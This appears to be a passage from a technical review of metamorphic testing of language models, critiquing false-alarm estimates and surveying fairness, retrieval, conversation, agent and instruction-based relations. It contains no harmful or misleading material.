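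The evidence for recommending MR-142 is thin. It was run on one task, so inspecting three violations from each of the three models gave only nine cases. Even if all nine were real faults, a false-alarm rate of up to 28% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level.

False alarms can also occur here when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a text describes Charles II as the son and successor of Charles I. A model might call Charles I the "father" of Charles II and, after the swap, call Charles II the "successor" of Charles I. Both answers are right, but "successor" is not the inverse of "father", so a comparator that accepts only "son" would report a violation.

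A comparator based on meaning may not recognise opposites either, because words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's embeddings for "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846. LLMorph uses a different model, but if that model also gives "parent" and "child" similar embeddings, a test that requires the two answers to differ could reject a correct pair.

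The 80% therefore doesn't measure how often models confuse a parent with a child. A better test would make the model choose from a fixed list of relations, tell it which one to report when several apply, and look up the inverse in a table. The comparator would then only need to check for an exact match.

### Why 18% times 62% is not the rate of real faults

Cho and colleagues sampled three violations from each combination rather than sampling from all the violations together, so relations with few violations count as much as relations with thousands. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of real alarms gives 11%, but this is therefore not a valid estimate of the share of tests that found a real fault.

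For example, MR-34 (remove keywords) produced about 9% of all the violations, and the four relations for joined and chained statements together produced about 0.1%. Cho and colleagues ran MR-34 on four tasks and each of the other four relations on one. Up to 36 of the inspected cases, or almost 4%, could therefore come from MR-34, and up to 36 from the other four relations combined.

An invented example with two relations shows how much this can matter:

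| | Test groups | Violations | Share that are real | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation A | 1,000 | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Relation B | 1,000 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| **Both** | **2,000** | **420** | **33%** | **138** |

In a balanced sample, 60% of failures would be real violations, halfway between 30% and 90%. Multiplying this by the overall failure rate of 21% would put real violations at 12.6% of test groups, but the actual figure is only 6.9%.

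The correct calculation weights each combination by its number of violations. If combination c has $n_c$ test groups and $v_c$ violations, of which a share $t_c$ are real, the rate is

$$\frac{\sum_c v_c\, t_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

For LLMorph, this could be higher or lower than 11%, depending on whether the relations with the most violations also have the most false alarms.

Even the corrected figure would differ from the models' fault rate, because it would leave out wrong answers that passed the tests and would count one unstable source answer several times if that answer caused violations of several relations.

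### Running the failures again

Of the violations that Cho and colleagues tested in ten runs, 28% occurred in all ten. They conclude that the failures are reliable and not caused by randomness, but this is too strong for the 39% that occurred in five runs or fewer, because those tests passed at least as often as they failed.

They then broke the results down by what the manual inspection had found:

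| Type of violation | Failed all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real faults | 21% |
| All false alarms | 23% |
| False alarms from a bad transformation | 46% |
| False alarms from the "unknown" problem | 0% |

The follow-up inputs stayed the same in every run, so a bad one could cause the same false alarm each time. A false alarm from the comparator is less likely to recur, because it often depends on the exact wording of the answers. On a later run, the model may write "unknown" in both answers, and the test passes.

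Suppose a tester kept only the violations that failed all ten runs. With the proportions in the inspected sample, the share of real faults among them would be

$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.21}{0.62 \times 0.21 + 0.38 \times 0.23} \approx 0.60$$

This is no better than the original 62%, and the tester would have thrown away 79% of the real faults. Repetition is more useful when a person also checks the follow-up inputs. If they confirm that the input is sound and the test fails every time, the fault is almost certainly real.

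Repeating a test group also doesn't show whether the transformation made the difference, unless the tester looks at how the source answers vary. Suppose a model labels the same pair of sentences "neutral" 70% of the time and "entailment" 30% of the time. If $p_a$ is the probability of answer a, two runs on that pair will disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2 = 1 - (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42$$

A paraphrase that had no effect would therefore produce a violation 42% of the time. If the paraphrase reversed the model's preference, to 30% "neutral" and 70% "entailment", the violation rate would be 58%. A tester who saw a few violations could not tell these two cases apart. Counting how often each label occurs before and after the paraphrase would show the reversal much more clearly.

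### Filtering out bad inputs

Bad transformations cause the largest share of false alarms. One remedy is AEON, which Huang and colleagues designed to remove these transformations automatically before anyone inspects the results.

Huang and colleagues first used four existing methods, including CheckList, to generate 8,000 altered texts for sentiment analysis, inference and duplicate question detection. Tests of BERT models on these texts reported 3,262 errors. They sampled 500 of these reports, 100 from each of five datasets, and paid three people to judge each one. In 44% of cases, the alteration had changed the correct label, so the report was a false alarm. The judges also found that 71% of the sampled texts had lost the original meaning, 57% were unnatural, and only 15% had neither problem.

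Huang and colleagues' sample implies that about 1,827 of the 8,000 texts exposed real errors. They estimate 1,435, but that figure is 44% of 3,262, which makes it the estimated number of false alarms.

AEON gives each altered text two scores. The first measures whether the meaning has stayed the same. A comparison of two whole sentences can easily miss a change to one important word, because all the other words still match. AEON therefore finds the places where the texts differ and also compares the few words around each change. If m is the lowest similarity among these short stretches, a their average and w the similarity of the whole texts, the score is

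$$0.1\,m + 0.2\,a + 0.7\,w$$

Neighbouring words help show which meaning of an ambiguous term is intended. One altered text changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" when describing an iPhone. "Charged" and "indicted" are close synonyms in a legal context, but the nearby words "iPhone" and "plugged into" show that "charged" refers to the battery here.

The second score measures how naturally the text reads. AEON hides each word in turn and uses BERT to estimate the probability of that word in the gap. It then combines the lowest probability with the average, so a single very odd word lowers the score.

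One of the generated texts changed a film review from "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece". It scored 0.58 for meaning, far below the 0.87 threshold for sentiment analysis, so AEON rejected it. It scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the 0.21 threshold, which is reasonable because the new sentence is good English.

Filtering lowered the share of reports that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues don't report how many texts the filter kept, so it may also have removed many real errors. They also seem to have set the thresholds and measured the improvement on the same 500 reports, in which case the filter might do less well on new ones.

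A tester would have to adapt AEON for some relations. For a difference relation, the filter should remove texts whose meaning has changed too little, so the tester must reverse the test on the first score. The second score is unsuitable for typing errors, because a text with a deliberate misspelling is supposed to look unnatural. Filtering the inputs also cannot prevent false alarms that come from comparing the outputs.

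Training on bad inputs also does harm. Huang and colleagues added altered film reviews to the training data of a BERT classifier. The classifier was more accurate and more robust when they chose the reviews with the best AEON scores than when they chose reviews at random.

### Choosing which relations to run

A team can also reduce its costs by running fewer relations. Hyun and colleagues searched for a small group of relations that causes many failures and uses few tokens. They started from METAL's 240 robustness relations and allowed each test to combine up to four changes, such as a deleted letter and a synonym.

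Their search imitates evolution:

1. Create 100 random groups, each with 3 to 30 relations or combinations.
2. Run each group on 50 texts and score it.
3. Mix the best groups, and randomly add, remove or replace relations.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for up to 1,200 rounds.

In the simplest version, the score is

$$F = 0.5\,(1 - E) + 0.5\,C$$

where C is the number of tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and E is the average effectiveness of the relations. A lower score is better. As in METAL, effectiveness is the failure rate multiplied by the similarity of the original and altered texts.

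Hyun and colleagues tested four search algorithms on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, using sentiment analysis and summarisation. All four found better groups of metamorphic relations than random search. MOEA/D was the best, and the simplest algorithm was almost as good. A single MOEA/D search on sentiment analysis took about 12 to 18 hours, compared with 3.5 to 6.4 hours for the others. Each search used around 3.5 million tokens, so searching saves money only if a team reuses the chosen relations many times.

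Leetspeak, added random words and synonyms appeared in the best groups for both models and both tasks, and Hyun and colleagues call them "silver bullet" relations. But in Cho and colleagues' experiment, which also included Llama 3.1 70B, leetspeak had a failure rate of only 11%, one of the lowest among the changes to characters. Both results could be right, because the tasks, code and ranking methods differed. A team should test a supposed silver bullet on its own task before dropping other relations.

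Searching for failures can also favour transformations that ruin the text. Multiplying by similarity reduces this risk, but Hyun and colleagues compare whole texts, which Huang and colleagues found too insensitive to small changes. For example, removing "not" from "I do not like the movie" leaves most of the text intact but reverses its sentiment. Hyun and colleagues do not report checking any violations by hand, so it is unclear how many of the failures behind their rankings were real.

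Cho and colleagues suggest sorting the violations by relation and similarity score before inspecting them, but they did not measure how much time this would save.

A relation can have a high share of real alarms and still not be worth running. Cho and colleagues single out MR-102, the relation for capitals, because most of its alarms were real on several tasks. But its failure rate is close to what repetition alone produces. Inspectors count a violation as real if it exposes faulty behaviour, whether or not the capitals caused it, so MR-49, the simpler relation that only repeats the input, might have found many of the same faults.

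A team can estimate each relation's reliability by inspecting some of the violations from its own tests, but it needs more than the nine cases available for MR-142. If 6 out of 30 violations are false alarms, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 8% to 39%. That rules out a rate of 70%, but 30 violations per relation are too few to tell whether a relation with an estimated rate of 20% is better than one with 30%.

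## What the catalogue leaves out, and the relations written since

The catalogue of 191 relations stops at June 2024. Cho and colleagues' rules excluded fairness, and their design kept the task prompt fixed. The catalogue has few relations for some other subjects because researchers had published few. Later work has narrowed most of these gaps but closed none.

| Gap | Why the catalogue has it | State in 2026 |
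|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The search rules exclude it | Narrowed |
| Conversations of several turns | Few published relations | Narrowed |
| Searching for documents | Not among the 24 tasks | Narrowed |
| Agents | Not among the 24 tasks | Narrowed slightly |
| Instructions | The task prompt stays fixed | Narrowed |
| Languages other than English | The search took only papers written in English | Mostly open |
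| Long free-form answers | Comparators are unreliable | Narrowed |
| Four tasks with one relation each | Little published work | Open |

### What the 191 relations cover

Counted by task, the catalogue has 254 entries, spread like this:

| Relations per task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 32 | Sentiment analysis |
| 25 | Question answering without a passage |
| 24 | Translation |
| 17 | Finding names, summarisation, text classification |
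| 14 | Question answering with a passage |
| 8–11 | Content moderation, information retrieval, inference, toxicity detection, fake news detection, multiple-choice questions, relation extraction, text similarity |
| 4–7 | Dialogue, dialogue in character, yes-or-no questions, plagiarism detection with a query, labelling parts of speech |
| 1 | Coreference (deciding which words refer to the same thing), relations between word meanings, stance detection, plagiarism detection without a query |

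Only 12 of the 254 entries are for dialogue, although many people now use language models mainly through chat.

More relations would work for the four tasks at the bottom than the catalogue lists, because it records only the tasks on which researchers have used each relation. Cho and colleagues think that MR-1 to MR-4, which alter characters, probably suit any task, so a tester could already try them on coreference. Relations that use the structure of the task are harder to find. The only one for stance detection, MR-167, does not hold in general, as the example of Anna in the park showed.

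The required outputs are also lopsided:

| Required output | Relations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | At least 123 | 64% |
| Different | At least 21 | 11% |
| Something more specific, such as "stronger" or "opposite" | Up to 47 | 25% |

Six of the 123 allow the output to differ by the word that the tester replaced.

LLMorph implements 36 of the catalogue's 191 relations. Some of the other 155 have code elsewhere. METAL, for example, implements MR-11 and MR-12. At least 26 of LLMorph's 36 relations (72%) require an equivalent output, an even larger share than in the whole catalogue.

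### Changing only a demographic detail

A fairness relation changes the group that a person in the input belongs to, or the group of the person asking, and requires the same answer. If x[a] is an input that mentions group a, and x[b] is the same input with group b instead, the relation is

$$f(x[a]) \equiv f(x[b])$$

provided that the right answer does not depend on the group. At least one relation of this type is in the catalogue despite the rule. MR-75, for inference, replaces gendered words with words of a different gender.

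*Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) defines 14 fairness relations, one of them taken from METAL. GPT-4o mini wrote the prompt pairs. Llama 3.3 judged whether the responses showed bias for ten of the relations, and simple rules were enough for the other four. Here are eight of the 14, with results for 11 models. Precision is the share of inspected alarms that people confirmed.

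| Relation | Example of the change | Violation if | Failure rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an attribute | Key skills for an engineer → for a Catholic engineer | The judge finds bias | 42% | 0.98 |
| Change a name | Business advice for Khadija → for Teresa | The judge finds bias | 14% | 0.87 |
| State who is asking (from METAL) | Add "An agender person asks you the following question" | The judge finds bias | 7% | 0.89 |
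| Complete a sentence | What a child would dream of becoming → a child from a poor family | The judge finds bias | 85% | 1.00 |
| Reuse the answer | Ask whether the qualities listed for a bisexual developer suit any developer | The judge finds bias | 17% | 0.77 |
| Give a score | Reliability of a homeless person → of a landlord, from 1 to 5 | The scores differ by 3 or more | 3% | 0.92 |
| Answer yes or no | Is a person with red hair more likely to succeed? → with black hair | The answers differ | 20% | 1.00 |
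| Rank a list | Leadership styles for a gay leader → for a lesbian leader | The rank correlation is below 0.3 | 32% | 1.00 |

Across all 14 relations, the models failed 29% of 36,850 test groups. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest failure rate (21%), and Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, had the highest (47%).

The rates depend heavily on the comparator. A model that rated homeless people 2 for reliability and landlords 4 would pass the score test, which may be why so few test groups failed it. METAL's own comparator is too strict, accepting two answers only if they are identical or one contains the other. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues tried it on their data, it flagged every pair.

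In one clear case, Salamandra, a model developed in Spain, suggested different creative hobbies depending on the name in the prompt. It suggested writing fiction, outdoor photography and joining a writing group for William, while its suggestions for Isabella included cooking and baking.

### How many of the fairness alarms were real

Romero-Arjona and colleagues inspected 670 alarms by hand and report a precision of 92%. That figure excludes 86 alarms they classed as invalid, 57 because the change altered the meaning of the prompt and 29 because the model did not give a usable response. If these count as false alarms, as they would under the definition used for LLMorph, precision drops to about 80%.

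The inspectors also knew that the judge had flagged every case they reviewed, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In an earlier experiment, they labelled both flagged and unflagged pairs. On the open-ended relations in that experiment, 76% of the pairs Llama 3.3 flagged were biased, and it flagged 67% of the biased pairs.

That experiment also tested the main idea of metamorphic testing. Nine judge models received either both prompts and both responses or only the follow-up prompt and its response. They found 83% of the biased cases when given both pairs, compared with 40% when given only the follow-up. But they also raised more false alarms with both pairs, and precision fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

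Chance affects some relations more than others. Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran 134 tests ten times on each model and measured how much the verdicts varied. If p is the share of runs with the verdict "biased", their measure, entropy, is

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was 0.10 for scores and 0.52 for adding an attribute to an open question. A test has an entropy of roughly 0.5 when about one run in eight disagrees with the rest.

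Two controls would help show whether the demographic detail caused a violation. One is MR-49, which leaves the input unchanged. The other adds words that identify no group, such as "A person asks you the following question". If those words change the answer as often as "An agender person" does, the model is reacting to the extra text.

Another approach is to compare only the tone of the two answers, since useful advice can vary in content without being unfair. *GenFair* (2025) uses eight relations of this kind and reports fault detection rates of 0.73 for GPT-4.0 and 0.69 for Llama 3.0. Two details weaken these results. The paper's example of a counterfactual change should alter only the demographic group, but it also adds a negation, which could change the tone by itself. The paper also gives the temperature as both 0.7 and 0, and at 0.7 some differences in tone would be due to chance.

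*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) covers *intersectional* bias, which affects people who belong to several groups at once. A model might treat women fairly on average, and older people too, but not older women. Tests that change one detail at a time would miss this. The paper also found that tone was a more sensitive measure than sentiment.

### Demographic details in a retrieval system

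Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested three small models in systems that retrieve related text before the model answers. They added 21 terms for race, sexual orientation, gender or age, one at a time, to each of 100 texts. For each version, the system retrieved four online comments and the model classified the sentiment of the text. The added term changed the label in 30.2% of test groups for Llama-3.2-3B, 18.0% for Mistral-7B and 33.0% for Nemotron-8B.

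The paper's abstract describes this as violating up to a third of metamorphic relations, but the third is a share of test groups. Every group tests the same relation, that the label should not depend on the demographic term.

The search results changed too. In about 29% of cases, the number of toxic comments among the four went up or down. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that bias in retrieval was the main cause of the changed labels. Their follow-up paper, Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives counts that point the other way. About 74% of the changed labels occurred where the number of toxic comments had stayed the same. The counts also allow a comparison of failure rates:

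| Model | Number of toxic comments changed (612 cases) | Number stayed the same (1,488 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 16% |
| Nemotron-8B | 23% | 37% |

If a change in the number of toxic comments were the main cause, the first column should have the higher rates, but it does only for Mistral. Retrieval may still contribute in other ways, because all four comments could change while the number of toxic ones stays the same.

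The first paper also named race as the main cause, because racial terms accounted for 47% to 50% of the changed labels. But 10 of the 21 terms were racial, so they made up 48% of the tests. The follow-up paper corrects for this and finds no significant difference between the four categories in how often the label changed. In the search results, terms for sexual orientation had the largest effect.

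### When the detail should matter

One objection to fairness relations is that some demographic details should change the answer. A doctor will consider different causes of stomach pain in a pregnant woman of 25 and a man of 70. A relation that required the same advice for both would flag good medical advice as bias. It would also pass a system that recommended both patients a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

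The same problem arises outside medicine. Romero-Arjona and colleagues found that adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for tips on personal development changes what the user is asking for. A ranking of religious texts may also reasonably differ between a Christian and a Jewish perspective. Their judge could easily miss such cases because they wrote its instructions on the assumption that demographic differences never justify a different response.

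Oliveira and colleagues respond by choosing questions whose right answer does not depend on who asks. In 2026 they used 99 general questions, such as what people keep doing even though it is bad for the body, and they argue that any difference between the answers is an unambiguous violation. That claim is too strong, because the example question has many good answers. A model could say "smoking" once and "sitting all day" the next time.

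Their threshold makes the problem worse. A test group passed only if the two answers had a similarity of at least 0.85. The median similarity in the trial used to set this threshold was 0.48, so more than half of those pairs would have failed. With that many failures, it is especially important to know how often an unchanged question would fail. The study's other result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares two search methods on the same tests. Reordering the search results with a graph of related passages changed the failure rate by only 0.08 percentage points.

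For medical questions, a tester could keep the relation but narrow what counts as equal treatment. Two patients with the same symptoms but different religions should receive equally urgent advice, even if the wording differs. For a detail that should change the answer, such as a child's weight in a dose calculation, the right test is a difference or directional relation. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which details should change the answer, so choosing the relation requires expert judgement even though the individual tests need no labels.

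### Conversations

The catalogue's relations for dialogue mostly alter a single message or the description of a character. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the order and number of turns in a conversation of questions and answers. Suppose a user asks these questions about a passage:

1. Who founded the museum?
2. When did she open it?
3. How many rooms does the museum have?

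| Change | Effect on the questions | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle: ask the third question first | It still makes sense by itself | The same |
| Remove the first question | "She" in the second may no longer refer to anyone | The same only if the passage makes clear who "she" is |
| Repeat the third question | None | The same |

The example is invented, but it shows why a single output relation cannot cover every turn. After a removal, only some questions keep their meaning, so MORTAR automatically matches each altered question with a suitable relation.

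Guo and colleagues tested six dialogue systems and report finding over 150% more bugs per test case than a method that tests single turns. That is a good reason to test whole conversations, although question-and-answer dialogue is easy to check. In a conversation about a user's grief or a business plan, fewer turns could be reordered without changing which replies are correct.

A tester also has to decide what to do with the system's earlier answers. If a wrong first answer stays in the conversation, it may cause the system to get the next two questions wrong, and one fault will look like three. Supplying the same earlier answers in both versions of the conversation avoids this, but hides faults that appear only when a system builds on its own mistakes.

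### Searching for the right passage

The catalogue's ten relations for information retrieval are for picking out information from a text the system already has. A retrieval-augmented system must first find the text, usually by turning the question and every stored passage into embeddings and choosing the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's.

*MeTMaP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this step with groups of three sentences. The first is the base sentence, the second has the same meaning, and the third has a different meaning. An invented example is:

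- base: "The dog chased the cat"
- true match: "The cat was chased by the dog"
- false match: "The cat chased the dog"

If e(x) is the embedding of sentence x and d is the distance between two embeddings, the true match should be nearer:

$$d(e(x), e(x_{\text{true}})) < d(e(x), e(x_{\text{false}}))$$

The false match here has exactly the same words as the base sentence, so an embedding that mostly reflects vocabulary will put it nearer.

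Wang and colleagues derived eight relations from existing collections of sentences and used them to test 29 embedding models, each with seven measures of distance. None of the 203 combinations was right in more than 41.51% of the tests. The sentences are deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't mean that most ordinary searches return the wrong passage. The same weakness can also cause LLMorph and other tools that compare answers using embeddings to miss violations.

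MeTMaP tests only the search and MetaRAG only the answer, so a team with a retrieval system needs both kinds of test.

### Agents

An *agent* is a system in which a language model acts through other software, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar. Terragni lists relations for agents as an open problem. He suggests one relation for a system of several agents: within well-defined limits, changing the order in which the agents run should not change the final answer.

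*ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It compares the final state of the environment, such as the contents of the calendar, instead of the agent's messages. If S(x) is the state after the agent has carried out request x, and x′ is a rewording of x, the relation is

$$S(x') = S(x)$$

An agent told "Book a meeting with Anna at three on Friday" should create the same calendar entry as one told "Put Anna in my calendar for Friday, 3 p.m." The comparator checks the calendar entries and ignores how the agent describes what it has done, which avoids most of the difficulties of judging free text.

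The agents in this study used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. They completed 96.9% of tasks with the original requests and 88.1% after mild changes to the wording, so failures became almost four times as common. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

Comparing final states can cause both false alarms and misses. If the request is to book any free hour on Friday, two different calendars can both be right. If an agent emails Anna's salary to the whole company before booking the meeting, the calendar will still be correct. The tester has to count everything that matters as part of the state, such as messages sent and money spent.

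### Changing the instructions

A relation over instructions changes the task prompt p and keeps the text i the same. The simplest version requires f(i, p′) to equal f(i, p) when p′ rewords p. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* and most of the other prompt studies described earlier use this version.

Instructions also make stricter tests possible, because they specify something about the output. These examples are invented:

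| Change to the instructions | Required output |
|---|---|
| "A means positive and B means negative" → "A means negative and B means positive" | The other letter |
| Add "Answer in one sentence" | One sentence with the same main point |
| Add "Answer in French" | The same content in French |
| Swap two instructions that do not affect each other | The same answer |

The first is especially useful because it requires a definite new answer. A system that ignored the instructions and always answered "A" would fail it but pass a test that only reworded the instructions.

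The catalogue comes close to such relations in a few places. MR-99 adds a security instruction to a question and requires an equivalent answer. This counts as changing either the text or the task, depending on which part of the input the tester regards as the prompt.

Changing both the text and the prompt in one test would make a violation hard to interpret. A tester who wants to study the two changes together needs four runs, one for each combination of original or altered text with original or altered prompt. If the answer changes only when both are altered, neither change alone would have exposed the fault.

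### Other languages

Cho and colleagues included only papers written in English, but some of those papers cover testing in other languages, so the catalogue includes relations from work on Chinese. The tool MTF has since added ready-made changes for several languages, and the tests of position bias covered Chinese and Arabic. These are still isolated cases, and a relation that works in English may need new code and new exceptions in another language.

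For example, a tester checking a fairness relation in English can turn "an engineer" into "a female engineer" by adding one word. In Spanish, changing *un ingeniero católico* to *una ingeniera católica* alters every word. The follow-up text differs more from the source than it does in English, so a higher failure rate in Spanish would not by itself show more bias.

A tester can also ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers. The answers should agree on how many planets there are, but they may differ on which number to call in an emergency, since a system may reasonably guess the user's country from the language.

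### Long answers

Most of the relations that Cho and colleagues ran compare short outputs, such as a label or a sentence. Comparing two essays or two pages of advice is much harder. Exact matching fails almost every pair, as METAL's fairness comparator did, while a single similarity score for the whole text can miss one wrong number.

MetaRAG narrows this gap by splitting an answer into single facts. That makes small errors easier to see, but it also gives the comparator more chances to go wrong. Suppose it judges each fact correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it judges all ten facts in a correct answer correctly is

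$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

so it would raise a false alarm on about 18% of perfect answers. With 30 facts, the rate would be about 45%.

The tester can instead limit the answers. Romero-Arjona and colleagues told the models to write lists of at most 100 words without mentioning the demographic attribute, so that the judge could compare them more easily. Such limits make the tests more reliable, but the tests may miss faults that users would see only in longer answers.

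### Why counting relations does not measure coverage

A new relation adds little if it finds the same faults as an existing one. Suppose a team runs three relations on 1,000 source inputs and confirms by hand which violations are real:

| Relation | Inputs with a real violation | Of these, also found by replacing nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Replace nouns with synonyms | 60 | – |
| Replace verbs with synonyms | 55 | 50 |
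| Add a negation | 20 | 0 |

Replacing nouns and verbs together finds faults on 60 + 55 − 50 = 65 inputs. Replacing nouns and adding a negation finds them on 80. Both pairs contain two relations, and the better pair includes the relation with the fewest violations. In general, if $V_i$ is the set of inputs on which relation i finds a real fault, the quantity to measure is the size of the union,

$$|V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_n|$$

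and not n. Even this misses errors that none of the relations can detect, such as a false answer that the system gives every time.

Measuring the union takes a lot of work, because someone has to run the tests and inspect the alarms, so researchers have looked for ways to rank relations beforehand. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates ranking strategies on GPT-4.0 and Llama 3.0. Giramata's East Carolina University thesis, *Metamorphic Testing Prioritization for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, ranks fairness relations by a diversity score, on the hypothesis that more diverse relations find more faults.

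Ranking is valuable for fairness testing because the number of possible tests grows quickly when terms are combined. Of the 21 terms in the retrieval study, 10 are for race, 5 for sexual orientation, 3 for gender and 3 for age. Combining one term of each type gives 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 descriptions for every source text.

Earlier proposals for ordinary software measure how differently a program runs on the source and follow-up inputs. A relation that makes the program execute different lines of code has more chances to expose an inconsistency. This measure is difficult to apply to a language model, which performs much the same calculations on every input. Measuring how much the two input texts differ instead would favour changes that ruin the text, a problem that METAL's measure of effectiveness is meant to avoid.

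A more direct measure is to plant known faults and count how many the relations detect, as researchers do with conventional programs. For a language model, a tester could add hidden instructions to ignore the word "not", to prefer the first option in a list, or to give women shorter answers. Three well-chosen relations could detect all of these faults, while 100 equivalence relations on typing errors and synonyms might detect none. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so the result could be used to compare sets of relations but not to estimate how many real faults they would find.
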